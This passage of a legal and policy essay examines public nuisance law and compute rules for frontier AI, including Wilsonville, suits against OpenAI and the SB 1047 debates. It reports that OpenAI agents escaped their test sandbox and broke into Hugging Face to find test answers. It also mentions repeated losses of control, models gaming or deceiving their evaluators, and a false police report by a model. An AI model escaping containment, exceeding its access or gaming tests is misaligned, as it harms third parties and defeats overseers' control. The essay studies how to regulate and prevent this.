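The remedies under Section 3491 are criminal prosecution, a civil suit and abatement. When an official sues on the public's behalf, the court can forbid the conduct, order a clean-up or make the defendant pay for one, but it can't award damages for past injuries on the nuisance claim. The trial judge in the lead paint case ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead from homes. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

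Legislation can make a nuisance case much easier or block it. If a statute or ordinance declares something to be a nuisance, California courts generally ask only whether the thing exists. The Pennsylvania judges in the Kadash case refused to give a junk ordinance that effect. Section 3482 of California's code protects anything that a statute expressly authorizes. A law that licensed large training runs might therefore prevent the state from suing over them, unless the legislature expressly kept that right.

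### Stopping a landfill before it leaks

The doctrine of anticipatory nuisance sometimes allows courts to stop an activity before it injures anyone. A leading American example is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1981. A subsidiary of SCA buried drums of toxic chemicals in a 130-acre landfill, most of it inside the village and above an abandoned coal mine. The state's environmental agency had issued permits for the site. The village sued in 1977, before the chemicals had poisoned anyone's water.

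The village's experts testified that the mine could collapse and let chemicals into the groundwater, and that some of the chemicals could explode if they mixed. The company's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the landfill and dig up the waste and any contaminated soil.

The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. The justices found that a substantial injury was highly probable and wrote that a court "does not have to wait for it to happen". They considered the landfill already a nuisance because of its location and how the company ran it, even though the damage lay in the future. The court thus applied a condition trigger to a business that had all its permits. Geologists who later studied the site found that chemicals had moved through the ground much faster than predicted.

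Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought requiring a high probability of harm was too rigid. He would have required a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. Suppose one factory has a 90% chance of producing a bad smell, and another has a 5% chance of an explosion that would kill a thousand people. A court that always insisted on a high probability would stop the first factory and allow the second to operate, although the expected number of deaths from the second is 50.

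Ryan's approach suits fears about advanced AI better than the majority's, because the worst outcomes are severe but few people would call them highly probable. However, his approach sets no obvious minimum probability, so if a lawyer can describe a large enough disaster, even a tiny chance of it might justify closing a laboratory.

A state that sued to stop a company from buying its two-millionth chip would probably lose under the majority's test. The Illinois justices objected to putting those chemicals in that ground, not to the amount of waste, and the same drums might have been lawful at a safer site. The state would have to identify a comparable hazard in how the chips were used, such as a laboratory that couldn't contain the models it was testing.

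### The Hugging Face intrusion

California says it has found such a laboratory. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI says they inferred that Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models and tools, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

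In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, often over many steps. Bonta says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days.

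Bonta also alleges that the attack was one of many, and says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Other incidents in the complaint involve a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own critical systems, where agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so the public can't yet tell how serious most of the incidents were. They could range from a model briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have visited to an attack on a hospital.

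#### The claims and the possible penalties

The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC and makes claims under two laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring. The other is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised officials abate a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

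The state also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counts, their combined maximum is $88 million. California courts have sometimes counted one violation per victim of a deception instead, so a million misled customers could bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

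Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so the two smaller totals would hardly affect the company. A court order on how it runs its tests could affect it a great deal, for instance by forbidding it to test hacking ability with the safety filters off until an outside expert had approved the containment.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

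This was a statement to the press. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to answer it in court. Arguing that other labs have the same problem would be a weak legal defence, because several parties can contribute to the same nuisance. The repairs could help OpenAI more, because a judge who believed that the company had fixed its testing might see little left to abate. The claims for penalties over past conduct would remain.

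The hardest thing for the state to prove may be that the danger is public, since Hugging Face is one company and can sue for its own losses. Bonta argues in the complaint that another loss of control could endanger almost anything that runs on a computer or goes online. Until harm occurs on a larger scale, that is a prediction, and the state will need to support it with the kind of evidence the village produced in Wilsonville.

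### A hoarding case in form

The steps in California's case closely resemble those in a hoarding case.

| | Hoarding under Houston's draft | California's suit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How officials learn of it | Usually from a neighbour | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| How they investigate | Consent or a warrant | Subpoenas, which the state says OpenAI has barely answered |
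| What they must prove | Goods reasonably likely to create a hazard for another home | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public |
| Chance to fix it first | Written warning and reasonable time | None required before a suit |
| What can follow | $200 to $500 a day | An order to change practices, loss of profits, up to $2,500 per violation |

Unlike a Houston hoarder, OpenAI wasn't entitled to a written warning before California sued. But California has to prove more than Houston does. Houston can rely on a likely hazard alone, while California must also persuade a judge that the harm outweighs the value of OpenAI's work.

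The suit has little to do with accumulating computing power. Bonta identifies the danger as OpenAI's "failure to adequately secure and monitor the testing" of its models, and the introduction to the complaint doesn't mention how many chips the company holds. He could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had run the same test in the same way with a tenth of its computing power. Containing the agents properly would have prevented the attack even if the company had far more.

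Chips matter indirectly, since a company with more of them can run more agents at once. But Headwaters Wire reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. A few thousand chips would probably be enough to run that many, whereas the reporting threshold under Biden's order was about 100,000 H100s. A threshold that high would have covered OpenAI because of its size but missed a much smaller developer running an equally careless test.

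### Florida's suit and a request to freeze development

Florida's case against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT, a product that people already use. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misrepresenting the chatbot as safe. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and made children addicted to it. The state wants the court to end these practices in Florida and to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance". The suit's ten counts include public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

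The parties spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case, and three months after filing, no judge had considered whether ChatGPT was a nuisance. By July, Florida wanted the case back in state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back in September because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

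Florida then went further. On 28 September it requested a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such a limit on development would affect OpenAI's work everywhere, although the harms in the complaint come mostly from conversations with a finished chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the request was still pending in mid-November.

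It is hard to tell whether the suits have changed OpenAI's behaviour. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI announced a pause on 25 September, three days before Florida's request, and the pause ended on 1 October. If both accounts refer to the same pause, Florida's September request can't have caused it, though the June lawsuit may have contributed.

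Four nonprofit groups went further than either state on 12 November, when they asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely partly on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also describe incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police.

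Bot Mutiny reports that the groups argue the conduct is a public nuisance, but their formal claim is under the competition law. That choice makes sense because a private party in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury of its own. Private plaintiffs suing under the competition law must still show that they lost money or property.

The groups object to five practices, including developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. The list does not include buying or holding a large number of chips. Under a freeze, the companies could still use every chip they own to run existing models, provided those models didn't fall under one of the objections.

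### The dispute over modern nuisance suits

All these suits use an old doctrine for a problem that legislatures have only begun to address. Governments have done this before, with mixed results. In the 1990s, tobacco companies agreed to pay the states $246 billion after suits based on public nuisance. All fifty states later sued opioid manufacturers or distributors and obtained billions of dollars in settlements. But most nuisance suits over products such as handguns and lead paint failed. Kendrick, who defends the doctrine, accepts that its record in court is at best "checkered".

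#### A crime, a tiger and a thatched roof

Critics complain that almost anything can be a public nuisance. Kendrick opens her article with the British legal scholar J.R. Spencer's list of things that have at some time counted as one, including obscene phone calls, a thatched house in the town of Blandford Forum and a tiger in a pen beside a highway. In 1895 the US Supreme Court approved an order that used the doctrine to break a railway strike.

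The tiger and the strike illustrate both sides of this dispute. People should not have to wait for a tiger kept beside a highway to escape before they can act, and few legislatures would think to pass a law against keeping one there. But a doctrine flexible enough to cover the tiger also let officials suppress a strike by a labour movement they disliked. An AI company can reasonably ask how it could know in advance which tests are unlawful.

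California has a partial answer, because Bonta relies on OpenAI's own promises. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI can hardly claim to be surprised by a standard it wrote. But a developer that promises less gives the state less to use against it. A recent Future of Life Institute assessment, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances. Lawsuits based on broken promises could encourage more of this, unless the law sets a minimum standard that companies can't remove.

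#### What the Oklahoma court rejected

Oklahoma's opioid suit was the first in the country to go to trial. Two manufacturers settled, Purdue Pharma for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. Johnson & Johnson went to trial, and in 2019 a judge ordered it to pay $572 million, later reduced to $465 million to correct a calculation error. The state appealed, seeking about twenty times as much. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the judgment, ruling that the state's nuisance law didn't cover the company's conduct. The state had collected $355 million by settling the same kind of claim that its highest court later rejected. Critics say this shows that governments can use a doubtful theory to extract money from companies that fear a trial.

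The Oklahoma justices reasoned mainly that selling a lawful product rarely violates a right that the whole public shares, that a manufacturer loses control of its product after the sale, and that nuisance liability could make the manufacturer responsible for that product forever.

The objection about control is much weaker against California's suit. Johnson & Johnson couldn't control how people used its pills at home, but OpenAI was running the agents itself, in its own research environment, and could have stopped them if it had been watching closely enough. OpenAI is therefore more like the company that owned the landfill than a drug manufacturer. The objection about endless liability also has less force, because Bonta wants changes to how OpenAI currently tests its models.

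Florida's suit is more vulnerable. ChatGPT is a lawful product with many users, and Rhode Island's highest court held in its 2008 lead paint decision that injuries to many individuals don't amount to a violation of a public right. A teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself has suffered a terrible private injury, for which his family can sue. Florida can reply that OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT after people sign up and can change it overnight, while a drug company can't change a pill it has already sold.

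#### Judges as regulators

The most serious objection is the fear, which Kendrick describes, that nuisance suits let executive branch officials use the courts to solve problems that belong to legislatures and regulators. A San Francisco judge could write the rules for testing AI models after hearing only from Bonta and OpenAI, and a Florida judge could write different rules for the same company. Neither set of rules would apply to OpenAI's competitors, so the company has a point when it says the state has singled it out.

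The objection is stronger because California's legislature has already considered the subject. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was conducting. Lawmakers had softened the bill to overcome industry resistance. An opponent of the suit could say that Bonta is trying to get from a judge what the state couldn't get through the legislature.

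Kendrick replies that public nuisance is most useful when the regulatory system has failed. She says this happens when regulators don't do their job, when companies deceive them or break their rules, or when ordinary lawsuits give the victims no remedy. California alleges something close to deception, and the reporting gap in SB 53 looks like a regulatory failure. The lack of a remedy fits less well because Hugging Face can bring its own case, though people who merely face a risk from the next escape mostly can't.

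The reply is persuasive for California's suit. Section 3482 protects only what a statute expressly authorises, and a legislature that doesn't require a company to report a loss of control hasn't authorised the company to attack other people's computers. The reply is less persuasive for the nonprofits' suit, because a single trial judge is badly placed to decide whether a country should stop developing advanced AI. That decision involves the economy, national defence and medicine as well as safety.

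Kendrick would base the doctrine on the familiar principle of injury law that a person who creates a risk owes duties to the people it endangers. Under this principle, a company that fills a building with chips owes the public a duty only if the chips, or what it does with them, create a risk.

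## Writing a compute rule that turns on dangerous conditions

A compute rule can use a number to decide whom officials watch and a dangerous condition to decide whom they restrict. In this two-stage design, anyone above a fixed amount of computing capacity must register, report incidents and admit inspectors, but may keep every chip. The regulator can limit what an operator does only after showing that something is wrong, for instance that a laboratory can't contain the models it tests. The core of such a law might fit into two sentences:

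> Anyone who controls or rents computing capacity equal to 10,000 H100 chips must register and admit inspectors. Nobody, whatever their capacity, may continue an activity while it creates a dangerous condition listed in this Act.

The compute threshold can be rough, because officials use it only to decide where to look, as they would use a neighbour's complaint in a hoarding case. The list of dangerous conditions has to be much more exact, because a company may lose weeks of work when an inspector finds one.

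### California's dispute over acting before harm

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had much of this structure. It applied to developers based on the size of their training runs and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Much of the debate over the bill was about what the attorney general could do before anyone was hurt.

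The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the bill's 20 March version, under which the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost without showing any harm. A court could order a shutdown or make the developer delete the model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) asked lawmakers to cut back this early enforcement. It argued that the state might be wrong about which precautions work, because companies were still discovering them. Under its proposal, the state could still act early if a developer failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the state should wait until after a catastrophe, when a court could consider how good the plan had been.

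The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), nearly reversed the March arrangement.

| Proposal | Available before harm or an imminent threat | Available only after harm or an imminent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, 20 March 2024 | Penalties of up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Injunctions, shutdown, deletion, damages |
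| Anthropic, July 2024 | Enforcement of the duty to have a plan, follow it and be honest about it | Nearly everything else |
| Bill as passed, August 2024 | Injunctions | Penalties on developers of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |

The August arrangement suits a condition trigger better. An injunction needs a judge's approval and can make a laboratory repair its test environment, whereas an early fine punishes a company for a disaster that may never happen. In an August letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but still called the injunction power "a vector for overreach". The worry was fair because the bill relied on terms like "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk".

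The veto left open when the state may act. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to the quantity trigger because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and because the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. A drafter can meet much of this objection by applying the list of dangerous conditions to everyone and using size only to decide who must register and undergo routine inspection.

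The final text also exempted training and "reasonable evaluation" from its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Some exemption makes sense, since Anthropic had warned that an earlier wording could stop outsiders from testing an untested model. But this one left a gap that mattered later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The state could have argued that such a test was unreasonable, or relied on the bill's other duties, but a new rule should cover testing expressly.

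Anthropic has since moved towards earlier enforcement. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53 because the bill required disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for something close to the two-stage design. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the essay proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold and government power to block unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that critics would probably accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is reasonable, but the company did say in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

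### Who has to register, and at what size

A legislature can place the duty to register on the chips' owners, operators or renters. Owners are the easiest to find, but renters know what the chips are doing. The simplest answer is to require all three to register. The same chips will then appear more than once, which does no harm in a register but would distort the count used for a cap.

The right threshold depends on what the register is for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommends choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. It describes four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of a model, its abilities or its effect on the public. A count of chips suits a register of places to inspect, but a power to block releases should depend on what the model can do.

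Biden's reporting threshold of about 100,000 H100s would miss a laboratory with 20,000, even though that laboratory could train a model to the EU's compute threshold in about two weeks. A threshold of 10,000 would catch it. A threshold of a few dozen chips would also cover university departments and leave inspectors with thousands of files they would never open. The agency should be able to change the unit as well as the figure, since a count of H100s will mean little once newer chips have replaced them.

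Small operators would still have to avoid the listed conditions. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. If the conditions refer to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities, few small firms will have to do much to comply.

The register should count all capacity under common control. SB 1047 would have let a court disregard the legal separation between companies in a group, but only if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate a remedy. That test works for collecting a penalty after a violation, but it is too slow for registration because the regulator would have to prove a motive before it could learn how many chips the group had.

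### Conditions that an inspector can test

"Inadequate security" is a poor condition because two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a site meets it. A better condition specifies what the inspector has to observe. These examples are invented, but each could go into a statute or a regulation.

| Condition | What the inspector would have to find | First order |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security | Hired testers reached the stored weights of a model with a demonstrated dangerous ability | Disconnect the storage and repair it |
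| Failed containment | A model under test reached a network outside its test environment | Stop that kind of test |
| Unmonitored testing | Agents ran with safeguards off and nobody able to halt them | Stop until monitoring works |
| Unsafe release | A model passed a set level on a weapons or hacking test, and testers defeated its safeguards | Hold or withdraw the release |
| Unreported incident | Logs show an incident, and the deadline for reporting it has passed | Report it, pay a penalty and accept more inspections |

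An open route to the internet is itself a danger, while a failure to report an incident may be a sign of danger or only of a careless compliance office. That failure therefore justifies a penalty and further investigation, but not by itself an order to switch off chips.

A compute rule could borrow wording from company safety frameworks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Under the commitments, people should also be able to tell whether a model has crossed that level. SB 1047 would have made part of this law by requiring developers to describe, in terms an outsider could check, the conditions under which they would shut a model down.

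Many of these promises concern how much a model helps someone do harm, which requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose novices with an internet search complete 8 of the 20 steps in a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen, and novices with the model complete 12. The model's contribution is the difference of four steps, since novices completed the other eight without it. Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. If experts think a difference of six would be dangerous, the rule might apply at four, because the test could have missed some of the help a determined user would get.

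Because companies can weaken their own promises, the statute should set a minimum that every framework must meet, and require companies to give notice before a weaker version takes effect. Companies could still promise more than the minimum.

### Inspectors and their evidence

Private auditors have skills that government inspectors may lack, but not the inspectors' legal authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors access to confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how a company allocates its compute. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends that the most advanced developers adopt the second soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels were not yet feasible when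 the paper was written.

A regulator must therefore assume for now that a determined company could mislead its auditor. SB 1047 would have made this problem worse by letting each developer hire its own auditor once a year, because an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. The regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the audit.

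Once a year is also not often enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and software. They want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A certificate that a test environment is secure might be issued for one model with no internet access, and expire when the laboratory adds a web browser.

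Companies that rent out chips can supply independent evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these providers could probably use billing and technical records to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used. Without seeing the customer's code and data, they can't tell whether it ran a particular safety test. Their records can confirm the amount of computing that puts a developer on the register, but mostly not the condition that justifies an order. The records are also less independent when the same company is both provider and developer, as Google is.

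Somebody inside the laboratory would see more than somebody outside it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" among Amodei's latest proposals for legislation. An evaluator who can read the same dashboards as the staff might notice at once that nobody is watching a test. But after two years of working alongside the staff, the evaluator might become reluctant to report it, so the regulator should rotate these posts.

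Employees are the people best placed to report dangerous conditions in a data centre, as neighbours are in hoarding cases. SB 1047 would have protected employees and contractors who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to limit the protection to employees who reported false statements or breaches of the safety plan. A rule based on conditions needs the broader protection, because a worker may see a danger before anyone can say which provision it violates.

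### Notice, emergencies and appeals

Hoarders usually get weeks to clear an apartment, but that would be too long for some laboratories to be given to fix their security. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a developer could finish training a model at twice the EU threshold before the deadline.

A rule can avoid this problem by requiring the operator to suspend the dangerous activity at once but allowing a reasonable time to fix the cause. A laboratory with a leaky test environment could stop testing agents that day and take three weeks to rebuild the network, while continuing to serve customers on its other chips. For a missing document, 30 days' notice with no suspension would be enough.

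SB 1047 allowed 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. Requiring a brief alert within hours and a full account within 15 days would meet most of that objection. The alert needs to cover only what happened, whether it is still happening and whom to call.

To issue an emergency order, the regulator should have to show an imminent danger of serious harm, name the activity causing it, and stop no more than necessary. The order might expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. At $2 an hour per chip, wrongly idling 20,000 chips for that long would cost about $2.9 million. Shutting down a large cloud provider by mistake could also interrupt hospitals and payment systems. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption when shutting a model down, and regulators should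 do the same.

The agency can decide some of this in advance. The California Legislature's April 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required a new state division to describe which AI events would probably amount to a state of emergency, and what the governor could order in response. A published list would leave frightened officials less to improvise and make it harder for them to use a vague emergency against a company they disliked for other reasons.

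An operator should be able to appeal any order to someone outside the agency who understands the evidence. An order that responds to an emergency or a failed containment test should apply during the appeal, with a hearing within days. A disputed penalty can wait for the decision. The regulator should have to prove that the dangerous condition existed, and the operator should then have to prove that it has fixed the condition, since the operator has the machines. Before publishing a finding, the regulator should let the company correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

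### What it means to abate a danger in a data centre

Abatement orders for compute range from a brief pause to a forced sale, and they do quite different things.

A pause in training is usually the easiest measure to reverse. Developers regularly save the state of a run, so they can resume it later and lose mostly time. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which suggests that a company can survive a delay of that length. But pausing a run does nothing about a finished model that is already dangerous.

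The regulator can restrict how a finished model is used, for example by allowing it to run only without internet access or only for approved customers. Keeping the model inside the company is a poor remedy if containment failed there.

Cutting capacity is blunter. Heim and colleagues note that a compute provider can slow a customer's access, reduce its chips, stop one workload or refuse service. Stopping the workload is best if the provider can identify it. Otherwise, reducing the customer's chips limits how many agents can run at once, which gives more time to respond but doesn't fix the fault.

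The March version of SB 1047 let a court order a developer to delete a model. Anthropic proposed "full securing" instead, which means deleting every copy except a few in highly secure storage. Full securing is usually the better order, because a court can reverse it if the evidence turns out to be wrong, and investigators may need the model. Deletion makes sense when nobody can store any copies safely.

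A forced sale is the least useful response to a safety failure, because the buyer would keep using the chips, perhaps less carefully, and the seller could keep a copy of the dangerous model. A forced sale makes more sense when the size of the holding is itself the problem, as when one company controls most of a market.

An abatement order stops only the laboratory whose model failed its tests. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier AI, includes arrangements in which several developers agree to pause when any one of their models fails. These agreements remove the temptation to overtake a rival that has paused, but they also restrain companies whose own models passed, and they may violate antitrust law because they are made between competitors. In the strictest version of the proposal, the law requires developers to test for dangerous abilities and pause if they find them. This mostly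 avoids the antitrust problem and fits easily into a rule based on dangerous conditions.

### The case for a cap, and the case for liability

The best argument for a pure cap is that officials may be unable to recognise a dangerous condition in time. If tests miss the worst abilities, or models learn to behave well during testing, officials who rely on those tests will approve dangerous models. Officials can check a count of chips against sales records and electricity use without relying on the company's word. A cap also slows everyone subject to it, which gives safety research time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar case for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, though not for a limit on chips.

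A compute cap's benefits depend heavily on who obeys it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. That overstates the difficulty a little, since a few companies own most of the chips. But one large holdout could defeat a cap meant to slow frontier AI development. By contrast, repairing a laboratory's containment makes that laboratory safer even if no other country acts.

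Anthropic's July letter contains the best case for relying on liability. Developers can change precautions faster than an agency can change a regulation. Anthropic's leaders spent months writing its safety policy, but the first attempt to apply it to a product exposed many ambiguities. A statute based on that first draft could have locked in the mistakes. Liability also doesn't require a new agency. A company that thinks catastrophe is impossible can ignore the risk, but it will be liable for the damage if it is wrong.

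That argument works for harms that a company can pay for. Even Anthropic's proposal let the state act against an imminent catastrophe, so it wasn't purely a liability rule. A drafter can keep most of the advantages of liability by listing only the conditions a company must avoid, letting the company choose its precautions, and stating that compliance with an order is no defence if somebody is hurt.

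### Three invented cases

Four simple hypothetical rules illustrate the triggers. The act rule forbids anyone to acquire AI chips without a licence. The quantity rule caps each company at 50,000 chips. The condition rule forbids the conditions listed earlier, and the harm rule makes operators pay for injuries. None of the operators below has a licence, and all the chips are H100s.

| Operator | Act | Quantity | Condition | Harm |
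|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure cloud provider, 200,000 chips | Violation | Must give up 150,000 | No violation | Nothing to pay |
| Laboratory, 20,000 chips, failed containment tests | Violation | No violation | Must stop the tests | Nothing to pay until someone is hurt |
| Owner with 90,000 chips in ten companies of 9,000 | Ten violations | No violation unless the law adds the companies together | No violation unless one is unsafe | Each company pays only from its own assets |

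The cap could perversely move chips from a secure owner to one that can't contain its models. The cloud provider must sell 150,000 chips, and the laboratory, which is 30,000 below the limit, may lawfully buy some of them. A licence could prevent this if officials asked about containment before granting it, but the decision would then depend on a dangerous condition anyway.

Under the two-stage design, the cloud provider registers, lets inspectors in and keeps its chips. It must also know its largest customers and be able to cut them off, as SB 1047 would have required. If a customer runs a dangerous test, the first order goes to the customer, and the provider has to act only if the customer refuses.

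Suppose the laboratory is above the registration line and its agents reached the outside internet in 3 of 50 trials. The laboratory must report this and stop that kind of test the same day, though it can keep training a harmless weather model. After the repair, no agent escapes in another 50 trials. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the true escape rate were still 6%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in 50 independent trials. If the rate were 1%, even 300 trials would show no escapes about one time in twenty, and a test with 1,200 agents would produce 12 escapes on average. The inspector should therefore ask for several hundred trials and check that the laboratory has closed the route the agents used to get out.

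The owner of the ten companies has to register all 90,000 chips as one holding. Linked together, the chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days, while one company's chips alone would need most of a year. If all ten sites are secure, the only violation is the failure to register, so the owner pays a penalty and keeps the chips. An inspector should still ask early why the business needed ten companies.

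### Signs that the rule is failing

A rule of this kind can fail without anyone noticing because data centres, unlike hoarders' homes, have no neighbours to report dangerous conditions. The clearest warning sign is that the regulator keeps learning about incidents from victims or newspapers. The regulator should also inspect any laboratory that runs thousands of agents but reports nothing for a year. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse events, such as reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. They suggest starting with a narrow definition of what companies must report, letting users report voluntarily, and giving some legal protection to people who report. Surprise inspections would also help.

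If the conditions are too vague, officials will reach different answers from the same facts. The agency can test for this by having two teams decide the same file independently, which costs less than discovering the problem through a run of successful appeals. If the teams often disagree, the agency should rewrite the condition before issuing more orders.

Companies will also control most of the evidence. Warning signs include late documents, heavy redactions, auditors who quote the company's own summaries, and reports that are inconsistent with a developer's electricity bills or cloud records. The law should let the regulator suspend an activity if the company refuses to provide specified logs of it, so that companies don't benefit from withholding damaging evidence.

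Companies may also train their models to pass the official tests. Scores would then rise while incidents stayed just as common, or a model would do well on familiar tests and badly on new ones. Raman and colleagues devote a case study to models that deceive their evaluators, which could happen even if the company is honest. Inspectors should keep some tests secret, replace them often, and compare the results with how the model behaves in ordinary use.

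Some harm will be done before any notice can be given. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a company could have waited until it was over to report it and still met a 72-hour deadline. The regulator can check whether the rule is fast enough by running unannounced drills and measuring the time from the start of a dangerous condition to an actual halt. If people are too slow, the operator should have to build an automatic stop into the test environment, such as one that cuts the connection when an agent contacts an unknown address. For the few tests where even an automatic stop might come too late, the law should require approval in advance.
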